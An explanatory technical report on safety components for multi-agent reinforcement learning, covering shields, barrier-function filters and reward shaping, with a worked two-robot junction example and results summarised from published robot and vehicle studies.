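# Safety coaches in multi-agent reinforcement learning

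## What a safety coach is and why teams of learning agents might need one

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Its intended uses include robot teams, drone swarms and self-driving cars, where an error during training can damage the machine or whatever is near it. A safety coach is a component, separate from the agents learning the task, that steers their training away from unsafe behaviour by correcting their actions, changing their rewards or advising them.

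This report uses "safety coach" as a convenient label for components that researchers call shields, safety filters, safety agents, guardians, teachers or feedback agents. No established method has that name. A few systems are called coaches, but their designers aimed to improve teamwork or make teams more robust, rather than to make them safer.

### Rewards, costs and joint actions

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent is called a learner while training is still changing its policy.

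The task reward measures only progress on the task. A separate number, the cost, measures harm, such as 1 for each collision. Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward would combine them into one score, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights need tuning and that the combined score does not guarantee any particular limit on harm. Constrained objectives are popular for this reason, since they maximise reward while keeping expected cost under a set limit.

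The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. At each step, every agent sees its own observation and picks an action. Together these choices form the joint action, which determines what happens next and what reward each agent receives, so an agent's reward depends partly on the other agents' choices. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with two options each have 1,024 possible joint actions.

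Many systems use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic, a network that estimates future reward, uses the whole team's observations and actions to help improve each agent's policy. Each policy takes in only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act without the critic after training. This arrangement suits a safety coach fairly well because training already allows for a component with information about every agent.

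Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019) note in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a central critic can steer agents towards a valuable joint behaviour only once they have stumbled on it. In a doctoral thesis that builds on that work, *Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Barde (2023) found that algorithms with a central critic did no better than fully decentralised ones at discovering the best team strategy on several coordination tasks with shared rewards. Learning to avoid harm poses a similar but worse problem, because a critic that learns only from the team's own experience needs some collisions in its data before it can predict them.

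### Two robots at a junction

In a simple invented example, two robots, A and B, meet at a junction. Both choose at the same moment whether to cross or wait, and both receive the same task reward. Each meeting is one episode.

| | B crosses | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A crosses | reward 12, cost 1 (collision) | reward 10, cost 0 |
| A waits | reward 10, cost 0 | reward 0, cost 0 |

The task reward measures how many robots get through the junction. It is slightly higher for two robots than for one, even if the two collide on the way, because damage counts only toward the cost.

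Suppose a robot learns from the task reward alone. If the other robot crosses, crossing earns 12 and waiting earns 10. If the other waits, crossing earns 10 and waiting earns 0. Crossing therefore earns more in both cases. If A crosses with probability p and B with probability q, the expected reward is 10p + 10q − 8pq. Its gradient with respect to p is 10 − 8q, which is at least 2 whatever B does, so a learning algorithm that follows the gradient keeps increasing p. Training therefore pushes both robots towards crossing every time, which makes them collide.

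Before learning, each robot might cross or wait at random, with equal chances. Both would then cross in a quarter of episodes, causing about 25 collisions per 100 episodes. As the robots get better at their task, they collide more often. Once each crosses nine times in ten, there are about 81 collisions per 100 episodes.

The good outcome is for exactly one robot to cross, which earns the team 2 points fewer than a collision but harms nobody. Either robot could be the one to cross, so they have to settle on which. If they follow identical policies and choose independently, they can rule out collisions only by both waiting forever and earning nothing. Something has to break the tie, such as a convention the robots learn, a signal between them, or a third component that can see both.

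Real experiments have the same structure but are more complex. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) places eight simulated agents, four at each end of a narrow corridor that all of them must pass through, and rewards them according to their distance from their goals. The study reports that heading straight for the goal increases collisions and stalls the team, and that the agents must take detours that temporarily lower their reward to get through. Unlike at the junction, a jam in the corridor eventually hurts task progress, so the task reward gives at least some indication of the problem.

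### Unsafe exploration, and why a team makes it worse

A violation is an event that breaks the stated safety rule, which here forbids collisions. Unsafe exploration is when a learner causes violations by trying things out. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of a mobile robot that drives into a ditch while learning in the real world. In the same year, OpenAI released simulated tasks for measuring progress on the problem. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the goal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

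At the junction, the first 25 collisions come from unsafe exploration, and the later ones come from a bad objective. A better reward could fix the final policies and still leave many robots wrecked in the early episodes. Kushwaha and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that make the finished policy safe from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. They write that the second goal is much harder and that guarantees for it usually need extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from.

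A lone robot can learn that a ditch is dangerous because the ditch stays where it is, but whether crossing a junction is safe depends on what the other robot does. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) describes safety as "an emergent property that concerns the coupling of all agents". In the payoff table, this coupling means that the cost can't be split into one part that depends on A's action and another that depends on B's. The cost is 0 when either robot crosses alone and when both wait, so the two parts would also have to add up to 0 when both cross, but the true cost of that collision is 1. No pair of safety scores that each depend on one robot's action can therefore add up to the correct cost in all four cases.

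Many methods place a separate limit on each agent. In *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) criticise this approach. They argue that safety belongs to the team, and give collisions between agents as an example. They also warn that limits restrict the exploration a team needs to discover how to cooperate. Agents that share a space can disturb each other's movements even without colliding, as in the velocity tasks that *Co2PO* (2026) uses, where agents must hold a target speed within a safety limit.

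The other agents also keep changing as they learn, which researchers call non-stationarity. Suppose agents A and B meet at a junction. If B crosses half the time, A's decision to cross ends in a collision half the time. After some training, B might cross nine times in ten, which makes the same decision nearly twice as dangerous, even though A hasn't changed and the junction looks the same. What A learned about the risk is now out of date because it was based on B's earlier behavior.

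The remaining problem is assigning blame. A natural rule penalizes each agent for the harm it added, meaning the harm that would have been avoided if that agent alone had acted differently. If robots A and B collide at the junction, A receives the full penalty of 1 because there would have been no crash had it waited. By the same reasoning B also receives 1, so the penalties add up to twice the harm. Both robots then have a reason to wait, and if both do, the team earns nothing. Splitting the penalty evenly corrects the total but doesn't show which robot should have waited. Kushwaha and colleagues consider the general problem of assigning responsibility for violations to be open.

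### What a coach can change

A coach has three places to act: the action carried out, the reward received, and the situations or advice that the learner meets.

The most direct way for a coach to keep a learner safe is to change its actions. The coach checks each action the learner proposes and stops unsafe ones before they reach the motors. Any step at which the coach overrides the learner is called an intervention. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained teams of mobile robots, using model predictive control to prevent actions that could lead to collisions during training. This technique predicts the short-term consequences of possible commands. A coach that blocks or replaces actions is usually called a "shield", particularly where engineers have written a specification, a precise statement of what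 counts as safe. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (2021) uses a centralised "safety filter", which sharply reduced violations while several agents were training but was still needed at test time. For a single learner, Yu, Xu and Zhang built a "safety editor", a second learned policy that adjusts the actions the first one proposes.

A coach that works through the reward lets the action go ahead and adjusts the reward for it, for instance by deducting points after a near miss. This combines easily with intervening on actions. In one scheme that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, a human overseer cancels dangerous actions during training and the learner also loses reward for each one, a deduction called a correction penalty, so that over time it stops proposing them. The 2021 work on safety filters suggests something similar as a next step,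 so that the agents' own policies might learn the safe behaviour and the filter could be removed.

Finally, a coach can change the learner's surroundings. In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of drones trains on increasingly difficult scenarios, and a scheduler lets the team advance only when its success rate is high enough and its collision rate low enough. After each advance, the scheduler retests the drones on every scenario they had passed and returns any where their performance has dropped to training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* uses an "automatic instructor" to rescue a single learner when it starts to behave dangerously. A coach can also give advice in words. The "safety inspector" in *TrustAgent* (2024) is a language model that reads each step another language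 model plans, labels it safe or unsafe, and explains why. Developers can then use those exchanges to train the planner. Human advice also counts as coaching, and *Parenting* (2019) uses a form of it loosely based on how people raise children.

These names don't correspond neatly to the three places. A "teacher" overrides actions in one paper and picks exercises in another.

### Coaches that had other jobs

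A reader searching for safety coaches will first find the systems that use the word "coach."

Roy and colleagues wanted agents to coordinate. They began with a toy game in which two agents act as the wheels of a vehicle that moves only if both turn the same way. When the researchers hard-wired a link that let the second agent choose whether to agree or disagree with the first, the pair learned much faster. Their CoachReg method tries to learn such a link. Each agent's network contains several sub-policies, and the agent selects one at every step. During training, a coach with access to all the observations selects one for the whole team. The coach learns to make selections that earn high reward and that the agents can predict from their own limited views. Each agent learns to match the coach's selection and to perform well with that sub-policy. The researchers remove the coach at evaluation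 and report consistent improvements in overall performance. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes the benefits of coaching can last after the coach is removed, but the researchers measured task performance, not harm.

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (2021) also describes a coach with a full view of the scene, again used for coordination. The coach sends each agent a strategy, as a list of numbers, once every fixed number of steps, and the agent acts on it until the next one arrives.

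The nearest thing to a safety coach by name, and probably the easiest to mistake for one, comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*. "Crashed" here means broken down. Their virtual coach deliberately disables some of the agents in training so that the rest learn to manage without them. At the start of each episode it sets a crash rate α, the probability that any given agent will spend the episode standing still or acting at random. The coach can hold α fixed, raise it steadily, or adapt it to results:

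αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + ρ(Iₜ − αₜ)

Here Iₜ is 1 if the team's performance reached a set threshold and 0 otherwise, and ρ is a small step size. With α at 0.10 and ρ at 0.003, reaching the threshold raises the crash rate to 0.1027, and missing it lowers the rate to 0.0997.

In a small grid world, two agents had to touch two buttons. When one agent broke down, a partner with ordinary training touched its own button and then wandered about, while a partner with coached training went on to touch the second button. The larger tests used battles in the video game StarCraft II, where agents crashed at a set rate and no coach was involved at test time. On a map with three learners and a test crash rate of 0.10, the average win rate rose from 56.9% with ordinary training to 79.2% with the adaptive coach. A coach that kept the crash rate fixed at 0.10 during training achieved most of that gain, with a win rate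 of 74.8%. On another map, with eight learners, the win rate rose from 68.6% to 71.3%, a gain well within the variation between the five training runs.

So the method seems to help teams keep winning when a member fails, though unevenly. It does not discourage the team from doing damage. At the junction, such a coach would occasionally freeze robot B, and robot A would learn to cross regardless, as it would have without the coach.

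### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about how a safety coach should act, and some think a separate coach is unnecessary. Some would block unsafe actions, so that when both robots propose to cross the junction, a shield makes one of them wait. Others would change the reward, since deducting more than 2 for a collision makes waiting the better response to a robot that crosses. Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand what to block or how much to deduct. A third group would instead train the coach to learn when intervening is worthwhile. Those who see no need for a coach would build safety into the agents by giving each a constrained objective. The newest proposal is to use a language model as the coach, which could turn a plain-English rule such as "never enter an occupied junction" into feedback for the robots.

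## The case for blocking unsafe actions

A penalty for colliding, however large, can teach a robot only after it has collided. Penalising near misses gives an earlier warning, but the robot still has to experience some near misses, and the penalty can't stop its next action from causing a crash. A shield checks the joint action before the robots carry it out, so it can prevent even the first accident. This is the strongest argument for shields, and it matters most where a single accident would do serious damage.

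Larger penalties don't solve the problem either. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained pairs of agents to cross small grid maps and kept raising the penalty for a collision. They began with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent. No penalty guaranteed a collision-free evaluation. Higher penalties made the agents take more steps, and on two of the four maps some agents stopped going to their targets. CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account only where the two are likely to conflict, did better. Collisions fell quickly at fairly low penalties but did not reliably reach zero.

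### How to build a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for single learners in 2018. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to teams and explained the construction using a row of six cells that contains a blue agent and an orange agent. Each agent can move left, move right or stay, and its goal is to reach an end of the row.

Engineers first write the specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time. The symbol □ means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not", so □¬unsafe means that nothing unsafe ever happens. In the row of cells, "unsafe" covers the two agents sharing a cell and joint actions that make neighbours collide, such as trying to swap places.

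Software then translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Two states are enough here. The automaton stays in the first state until a violation occurs, then moves to the second and never leaves it.

The engineers also supply an abstract model of the environment. For the row of cells, it tracks only the distance between the agents and how each joint action changes that distance. The model can be this crude because it only has to predict violations, and the agents learn everything else from experience. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build such a model for a team of search-and-rescue robots.

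Combining the model with the automaton produces a game. Each game state g records the situation in the model and whether a violation has occurred. At every turn the environment produces an observation l, the team answers with a joint action a, and the game moves to a new state δ(g, l, a). The team wins if it avoids violations forever. To find the states from which it can always do so, an algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states without a violation, and repeatedly discards dead ends:

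Wₖ₊₁ = {g in Wₖ : for every l there is an a such that δ(g, l, a) is in Wₖ}

When a round discards nothing, the remaining set W is called the winning region. Repeating the rounds matters for machines that can't stop at once. Suppose a cart needs two steps to stop and is one cell from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a collision. The algorithm discards that state, and in the next round it discards any state that leads only to it.

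During training, the shield only has to check whether the proposed joint action leads to a state in W. If it does, the shield leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a joint action that does lead to W, changing as few agents' actions as possible. For example, suppose blue is in the cell directly to the left of orange, and the agents propose that blue stay while orange moves left. The shield makes both stay and deducts a point from orange. Every shield in the study took less than two minutes to build on an ordinary desktop processor.

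### The veto at the junction

When both agents propose to cross the junction, the shield lets only one cross. The reward for the meeting is then 10 instead of 12, and nobody crashes. The veto has to depend on both agents' proposals, because A's proposal alone doesn't show whether crossing is safe or would cause a collision.

If A proposes to cross with probability p and B with probability q, the expected reward is now 10(p + q − pq). Two untrained robots that choose at random average 7.5 points per meeting, slightly less than the 8 they would average without a shield, but they never collide. As they learn, their average rises towards 10.

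However, the robots don't learn to take turns with the shield in place. The gradient with respect to p is 10(1 − q), which is never negative, so training still pushes both robots towards crossing. Once each proposes to cross nine times in ten, the shield overrides one of them in 81 of every 100 meetings, the same meetings that would otherwise have ended in a crash.

The rule about changing as few actions as possible also doesn't determine whether to stop A or B, because either choice changes one action, so the designer has to decide. If the shield always stops B and applies a correction penalty of one point, then when A crosses, B earns 9 by proposing to cross and 10 by waiting, which gives B a reason to learn to wait.

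### Central and factored shields

A central shield, which monitors the whole team, quickly takes more computation to build as the team grows, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint states and joint actions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps.

Their alternative, the factored shield, divides the map into regions and gives each region its own shield. To cross a border, an agent asks to leave one shield and join the next. If the second shield rejects the request because the move would cause a collision, the agent takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is. Each shield accounts for the possibility that an agent trying to leave will have to stay, so a rejection can't cause a crash in the region the agent is trying to leave. The researchers drew the regions by hand and left automatic division to future work.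 Other researchers have since trained shields from data, according to a short history of the field in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026). *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines shields through contracts.

The grid experiments used two learners, which gained 100 points for reaching their targets and lost 30 for hitting each other. The table gives results for CQ-learning, evaluated after 1,000 training episodes and averaged over ten runs. With either type of shield, the learners had no collisions on any map.

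| Map | Collisions, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

The central shield raised the reward on three maps and barely lowered it on the fourth. Part of the gain comes from avoiding the collision penalty, but on those three maps the agents also reached their targets in fewer steps. The shields acted throughout training and apparently stayed on during the evaluation, in which the agents still explored 5% of the time. Unshielded learners can be safe too, but it's hard to know in advance where they will be. On the MIT map, independent Q-learning without a shield also had no collisions, and its reward of 77.33 was slightly higher than that of any version of CQ-learning.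 On the SUNY map, the same algorithm averaged 72.6 collisions.

In a separate experiment, four agents learned a navigation task with MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent a central critic during training. The agents had to reach their targets without colliding in two layouts, "cross" and "antipodal". Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded teams had about 207 collisions in cross and about 14,419 in antipodal, while teams with factored shields had none in either. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that shields don't compromise learning, but the antipodal result only partly supports this, since the unshielded team earned a higher reward there.

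*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, 2025) proves that a filter that blocks unsafe actions does not lower long-run performance below that of the best safe policy, provided the filter is permissive enough. Intuitively, such a filter removes only actions that no safe policy would use. The proof covers a single decision process rather than a team of separate learners, and it requires the same filter to stay in place when the policy runs. In the paper's simulations, filtered training produced no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

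### Keeping a way to stop

A designer can list the few moves available to a grid agent, but not every action of a real robot, which steers and accelerates by continuous amounts. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes three ways to modify a learner's action. Masking removes unsafe options before the learner chooses. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for one the system has already verified. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

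Model predictive shielding is a form of replacement. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) adapts it for teams of robots, with a backup policy of braking as hard as possible and then staying still. Before the robots act, the shield simulates their proposed actions for one step and then the backup policy for up to 120 steps. If every robot comes to rest without hitting anything, the state after the first step is recoverable and the robots may take the proposed actions.

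Otherwise, some of the robots have to brake. Checking every combination would be slow, since N robots have 2ᴺ combinations of "continue" and "brake", so the algorithm starts with every robot continuing and switches only those in danger. Then it checks again, because one robot's braking can endanger another. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the middle of three moving robots is about to hit an obstacle, so it brakes. The robot on its right then has to brake too, to avoid running into it, while the robot on the left continues. If the search gets stuck, all the robots brake.

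The safety proof is by induction. If the current state is recoverable, every robot can brake safely, so the algorithm has at least one acceptable action. It outputs only actions that lead to another recoverable state, so the same argument applies at the next step. The proof assumes that the robots' motion is deterministic and that the simulator models it correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the shield on teams of three and four agents with three or four obstacles, over 500 episodes per setting. The agents had already trained with MADDPG and a penalty for collisions. The shield kept every agent safe in every episode, whereas without it fewer than half of the agents stayed safe throughout an episode in the hardest setting. Three-agent teams reached their goals nearly as often as without the shield, but four-agent teams did so substantially less often, probably because more encounters led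 to more braking. A simpler shield that made the whole team brake whenever one agent was in danger did much worse, often by a factor of ten.

The filter that Dawood and colleagues used for robot formations can make smaller corrections. At each step, each robot's filter plans a short sequence of commands that minimises a sum of penalties. One penalty is for departing from the learner's proposed action, another is for large commands later in the plan, and the rest grow exponentially as the robot gets close to its two neighbours or the nearest obstacle. The robot carries out only the first command, and then the filter plans again. Because closeness is weighed against the other penalties and has no hard limit, the filter does not mathematically guarantee that the robots will avoid collisions, though there were none in these tests.

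Dawood and colleagues trained three robots in simulation with a safety filter active, and the robots did not collide in training or in the final tests. They also learned faster, bringing their average formation error below half a metre within 1,000 episodes, compared with about 4,000 without the filter. Dawood and colleagues attribute the faster learning to more effective exploration, since a collision ends an episode early. In 1,000 simulated trials with obstacles, the filtered team reached its goal 96.2% of the time and never collided. Another learning algorithm, without a filter, reached the goal in 51.8% of trials and collided in 26.3%.

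The researchers then moved the trained policies to real robots and again saw no collisions, even when the robots started face to face, which they had never done in training. From that start, the robots took about 46 seconds to finish, while robots using the rival method took 22 seconds but bumped into each other on the way. All training took place in simulation because training on real robots would have taken about 100 hours.

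### Control barrier functions

Most of the recent work on continuous motion uses control barrier functions. A barrier function b assigns each state s a number that is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For two robots, b could be the gap between them minus a required margin. Suppose the state changes at a rate f(s) + g(s)a, where f describes how the system moves by itself and g describes the effect of the action a. Then b is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action that satisfies

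∇b(s) · (f(s) + g(s)a) + α(b(s)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the safety margin b changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases from there, so the smaller the margin, the more slowly the inequality allows it to shrink. With α(b) = 0.5b per second, robots with 2 metres to spare may approach each other at up to 1 metre per second. With 0.2 metres to spare, the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and with nothing to spare they cannot move any closer. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the inequality stays in that set, a property called forward invariance.

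A barrier filter finds the action closest to the learner's proposal that satisfies the inequality for every hazard. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) writes this as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which minimises ½‖u − u_raw‖² over the team's joint action u, where u_raw is the joint action the agents proposed. Each pair of agents adds a constraint, so a team of three has three and a team of 20 has 190, plus those for walls and obstacles. For 20 agents, the calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between commands.

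*HMARL-CBF*, a 2025 conference paper by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, combines barriers with learning at two levels. A high-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, such as cruising, and a low-level policy carries it out by solving a quadratic program with barrier constraints. The low-level policy also learns some of the program's settings. This stretches the definition of a coach, because the barrier is part of the policy rather than a separate component. The researchers trained 15 to 40 simulated vehicles at a time in five traffic settings, with the barriers active during both training and testing.

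Between 93% and 99% of vehicles reached their destinations, depending on the scenario and the version of the method. The best competing method reached 85% at a roundabout, 48% at a merge and 11% at a tollgate. Replacing the barrier-based skills with a controller that ignored safety cut the success rate to zero in four scenarios and 14% in the fifth. Much of the success also depended on learning the barriers' settings, since fixing them at the extremes of the permitted range gave a success rate of 52% at the merge and zero elsewhere.

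A learned approximation of a barrier filter runs faster than the filter itself but is less certain to keep agents safe. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the task and froze their policy, then trained a neural network to correct its actions, using solutions of the quadratic program as examples. The abstract claims zero violations, but the results give a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for the uncorrected policy and 2.3% for MACPO, a method that builds safety into the agents' own objective. The corrected agents covered 82.9% of their targets, while MACPO's covered 72.7%. The paper's definition of the violation rate is inconsistent with its figures, so it is unclear exactly what the 3.3% counts.

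Even an exact barrier filter can fail if it checks only one step ahead. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 12 metres per second, with a gap of 12 metres. If α(b) = b per second, the inequality allows exactly that speed. But a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 14.4 metres to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. As the gap closes, the filter will require harder braking than the car can manage, and the quadratic program will have no solution. Xu and colleagues explain that many existing filters for vehicles have this weakness, because their guarantees assume that a solution exists at every step.

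Their remedy resembles the braking test in MAMPS. The new barrier measures the smallest gap that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, rather than the current gap. Keeping this number non-negative means a safe stop is always available, so the filter always has a solution. The filter can also make smaller adjustments than MAMPS, which switches a robot straight to full braking when it intervenes. Each vehicle computes its own action after one broadcast of positions, speeds and routes.

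Xu and colleagues report that the filter prevented every collision in simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Existing filters let vehicles collide, lost their guarantee or braked fully far more often. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic, with 1,264 human-driven vehicles covering 115 kilometres, the filtered policies had no collisions and a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers'. The comparison favours the policies somewhat, because their vehicles shared their intended routes with each other, which human drivers can't do.

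### Training with a filter or adding one later

Some of these filters protect agents while they learn, and others only protect the public from agents that have finished learning.

| Filter | Active while agents learn the task | Active at the final test |
|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Yes | Apparently |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Dawood and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with extra tests without it |
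| Ahmad and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Deng and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | During fine-tuning; earlier, only as a reward | Yes |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Yes | No |

A filter added to a finished policy cannot prevent unsafe exploration during training. That may not matter if the agents learn in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. Such a filter also works with any policy. The argument about preventing the first accident applies in full only to filters that are active from the start of training on real machines. None of the studies in the table trained its team from scratch that way.

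Agents trained with a filter from the start can also come to depend on it. For a single learner, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained with only a barrier filter performed well with the filter on and markedly worse with it off. Gadipudi and colleagues used a standard algorithm to train a team under a filter, and the team had collisions in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

### When the model or the rule is wrong

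Critics of shields can accept every proof above and still object that the guarantees depend on the accuracy of the models behind them. The filter that Xu and colleagues designed is proven safe only if vehicles move exactly as a simplified steering model predicts, which they may not do on a wet road. The vehicles must also all cooperate, and their messages must arrive reliably and without delay. Even then, the guarantee covers only the moments when the controller runs, not the intervals between them.

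Ahmad and colleagues prove that obeying the barrier constraints keeps the vehicles safe, but in simulations with an approximate vehicle model, a few vehicles still failed to reach their destinations. Narrowing the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres reduced success at the intersection from 97% to 90%, because some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and others hit the edge of the road. In Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, agents that control their acceleration can enter states where no available action satisfies every constraint. The filter then allows some violation, with a penalty, so that it can still return an action.

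Other shields accept some risk by design. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to calculate the risk of every action before training begins, then masks actions according to a chosen threshold. In tests with a single agent near lava, the shielded agent committed few violations, while an unshielded one reached a reasonable reward but kept committing them throughout training.

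A correct model doesn't help if the specification leaves something out. A rule against collisions permits two robots to wait at the junction forever, and cautious filters can push them towards doing so. When Dawood and colleagues ran their three-robot policy on larger teams, there were still no collisions, but the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1% with three robots to 30% with eight. Deng and colleagues also warn that frequent corrections could leave agents deadlocked in narrow passages.

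Defenders of shields can reply that rewards also depend on a description of harm, and that a mistake in a shield is easier to find. Engineers can measure a braking distance or check a formula before any robot moves, but they may notice a badly chosen penalty only from what the agents learn. The shield's model can also be inaccurate, as long as its errors are on the side of caution. If a designer assumes that brakes are weaker than they are, the robots will be slower but they won't crash. This reply is convincing for collisions between machines whose motion engineers understand well. It is much weaker for harms that nobody can define precisely enough to write as a formula, because engineers can't build a shield without one.

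## The case for changing the reward

To penalise a collision, a designer only has to detect it after it happens, perhaps with a bump sensor or a human observer. A shield has to predict the collision, so it needs a model of how the robots move. Changing the reward therefore suits harms that a person can recognise but can't write as a formula.

Changing the reward also works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, since they all already use a reward. If training succeeds, the safe behaviour is part of the learners' policies, so the robots need no filter to check their commands.

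For teams, the best argument for changing the reward is that it can teach agents to coordinate. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) considers several agents that have to leave through the same exit. Blocking individual actions might prevent collisions, but it gives the agents no incentive to learn to go one at a time, so they could end up deadlocked. Similarly, both robots at the junction kept learning to cross with the shield in place. If a large enough amount is deducted from the reward for collisions, a robot does better to wait whenever the other crosses.

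Reward shaping adds an extra term to the task reward to guide learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that a badly chosen term can reward agents for going round in circles instead of finishing the task, as happened with a single agent learning to ride a bicycle.

### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

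In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A learner that moves from state s to state s' receives the extra reward

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the learner already uses. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs the learner that bonus, so going in circles gains nothing.

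To see why this can't change which policy is best, add up the extra rewards from the start of an episode, discounting each one:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a last term, which shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total reward with shaping is therefore

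Σ γᵗ(rₜ + F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)) = Σ γᵗrₜ − Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the final state must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the last term remains and acts as an ordinary reward or penalty.

With several learners, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko therefore work with Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. If all the other agents keep their policies fixed, shaping changes an agent's total reward by −Φ(s₀) whatever states and joint actions follow, so its best response stays the same. Because this holds for every agent, the game has the same equilibria however many agents receive shaping.

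Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the team reaches. Devlin and Kudenko prove that, given the same experience, a Q-learner with shaping makes the same choices as one without shaping whose initial value estimates are higher by the potential, Φ(s). The potential therefore works like a prior belief about which states are good. A single Q-learner that explores enough will eventually correct a bad belief, but several agents learning together may settle on a poor equilibrium.

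Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with two Q-learners and a short game. The first agent could lead them both to a safe state worth 9 points or to a risky one, where they gained 10 points for choosing the same action and lost 10 for choosing different ones. In 100 runs of 100,000 episodes each, agents without shaping learned the 10-point outcome 72% of the time. Potentials that encouraged matching actions raised this to 100%, and potentials that encouraged different actions lowered it to 0%.

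Even with the bad potentials, the agents settled for the safe 9 points instead of learning to mismatch, because mismatching was not an equilibrium with or without the shaping. Devlin and Kudenko then gave the agents a plain bonus of 30 points for reaching the mismatched state, without the deduction that a potential would impose for leaving it. The agents learned to mismatch this time, because the bonus had changed the game's equilibria.

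### Why a potential cannot make the junction safe

When robots A and B learn from the task reward alone, the only equilibrium is for both to cross, and potential-based shaping cannot change that. Suppose the designer gives the state after a collision a potential of −50 and every other state a potential of 0, with no discounting. The robots lose 50 points when they collide and get them back when the episode ends, because the final state has a potential of 0. A collision still earns 12 points in total, compared with 10 when one robot crosses alone. The shaping might make the robots more cautious for a while, but fully trained robots would still collide.

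If the designer doesn't return the 50 points, they become an ordinary penalty, which changes the equilibria. That change is necessary at the junction. Potential-based shaping is a safe way to speed up learning because it leaves the equilibria unchanged, but for the same reason it can't correct an unsafe objective.

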